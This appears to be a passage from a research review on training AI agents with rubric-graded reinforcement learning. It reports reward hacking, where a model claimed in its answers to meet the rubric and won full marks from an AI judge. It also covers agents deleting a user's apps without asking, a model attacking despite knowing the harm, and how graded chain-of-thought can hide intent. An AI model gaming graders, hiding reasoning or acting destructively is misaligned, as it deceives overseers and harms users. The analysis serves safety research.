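A judge that reads an account of the work can reward the account as well as the work itself. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer open-ended questions and had another language model, Qwen3-32B, check each answer against a rubric. Reward hacking appeared on science questions, where none of the rubrics concerned an agent's risky acts.

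In one version, the model first learned to imitate answers that a larger model had written with access to the rubric, and then went through reinforcement learning. After 600 steps, a phrase search flagged 75.2% of its answers for wording that referred to the rubric or called the answer correct, complete or sufficiently long. One flagged answer, which was supposed to derive a formula in statistical physics, got full marks from the judge. It included statements that it contained the full derivation, ran to at least 7,000 words and met the rubric criteria. Another model's answer, which actually wrote out the formulas, got 0.648.

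Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, this time telling it not to give credit for such claims alone. The model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The judge could evidently recognize the trick once told what to look for, but a trainer doesn't always know in advance what to tell it.

The model's preparation for reinforcement learning also affected the results. In another version, the larger model still had access to the rubric and gave the smaller model word-by-word guidance on its own attempts. After the same number of reinforcement-learning steps, the search flagged only 1.7% of answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.894 to 0.889.

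For their final comparison, Wang and colleagues used a stricter procedure. A different judge had to quote the text that met each criterion, and they checked that the quotation appeared in the response. This would work for a science answer, because a quotation can show the derivation itself. With an agent, a quotation such as "I have tested the backup" proves only that the agent wrote those words. A trainer would have to look for the test in the command log, which is a good reason to use programs to check any action that leaves a record.

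### Risks missing from the checklist

Even an honest agent has no incentive to guard against a risk that isn't on its rubric. If the migration rubric requires a backup but not a test of whether the backup can be restored, an untested backup earns full marks.

Loye and colleagues came closest to measuring such omissions. They removed one dimension at a time from the rubrics for Qwen3-8B and measured safety as 100% minus average risk. Safety was 84.1% with all four dimensions, 72.1% without response safety, and 78.4% without tool-use safety. Without argument safety, it rose to 90.3%, while tool-use ability dropped by 3.8 points. This odd increase in safety may mean the benchmarks fail to detect some errors in tool inputs, in which case they would also fail to detect the harm from leaving out the argument-safety checks.

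Single omissions are harder to find. People who revised a sample of 200 rubrics written by GPT-5.1 generally made them stricter. On the scale from −1 to 1, their revisions changed a task's score by an average of 0.07 for harmful tasks and 0.19 for sensitive ones. Scores from two rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote for the same sensitive task differed by almost as much, 0.17. The rubrics were therefore less dependable on sensitive tasks like the migration than on harmful tasks, which the agent should refuse.

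Human revision also can't catch a risk that the reviser hasn't thought of, but real losses can reveal one. If a database is lost after a migration that passed every check, the rubric probably needs another check.

### When the reasoning doesn't drive the act

An example from Loye and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell why an agent acted safely. A user asked an agent to free up space on a phone by clearing unnecessary files and apps. The agent trained with RUBAS asked which apps to remove. Agents trained with three other methods deleted two apps without asking, one of them apparently a banking app.

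Loye and colleagues credit the agent with recognizing the risk of permanent loss. But in its printed reasoning, the agent mentions only that it had no tool for checking the size of apps, so it needed the user to name them. An agent with that motive might delete the banking app as soon as it had a list of sizes. The rubric would still give the cautious act full marks, which is right if the aim is to reward acts, but those marks are weak evidence of what the agent will do in a slightly different situation.

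The opposite failure, in which an agent recognizes a risk and takes it anyway, is more dangerous. In the tests by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 attacked even though it could correctly report that the attack would harm a real person. A grader that gave points for recognizing the danger would have rewarded part of that behaviour.

SAVeR²'s score for agreement between reasoning and answer addresses such contradictions. Removing it lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's overall score on Beyond Safe Answers from 78.01 to 47.85. Agreement still doesn't prove that the reasoning led to the answer, because a model that had effectively settled on refusing could write a matching justification. A better test would be to edit the reasoning and let the model continue. If an agent still makes a backup after someone deletes every mention of possible data loss from its reasoning, those mentions probably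 didn't cause it to make the backup.

### Should graders see the reasoning at all?

Some developers read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, to catch bad intentions. Rewarding this text can make it less informative, because the model learns to write what is rewarded, even if that isn't what determines its actions. If an agent writes that it will skip the backup because nobody will notice, penalizing that sentence may remove the sentence but not the behaviour. As of September 2026, OpenAI says its graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning.

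Sun and colleagues, however, reasonably argue that a model's reasoning has to be safe too, because it may spell out dangerous instructions even when the answer refuses to give them. This argument is strong when users can read the reasoning, but much weaker for an agent whose reasoning only the developer sees, since harmful content there reaches nobody else and may be the best warning available.

RUBAS takes a middle course by requiring some reasoning without grading its content. This reduces the pressure on the reasoning but doesn't eliminate it, because reinforcement learning makes everything the model wrote in a successful attempt more likely, including the reasoning before a well-rewarded act. Hiding the chain of thought from the grader removes the direct incentive to write reasoning that the grader will reward, but the reasoning can still drift during training.

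A trainer could also ask the agent for a short risk assessment before it acts and grade that instead of the chain of thought. The assessment could contain the same kind of empty claims as Wang and colleagues' science answers, and a judge can only say whether a paragraph about risk sounds convincing. But the assessment could also include a probability of harm, which the trainer can check against what happens using a proper scoring rule.
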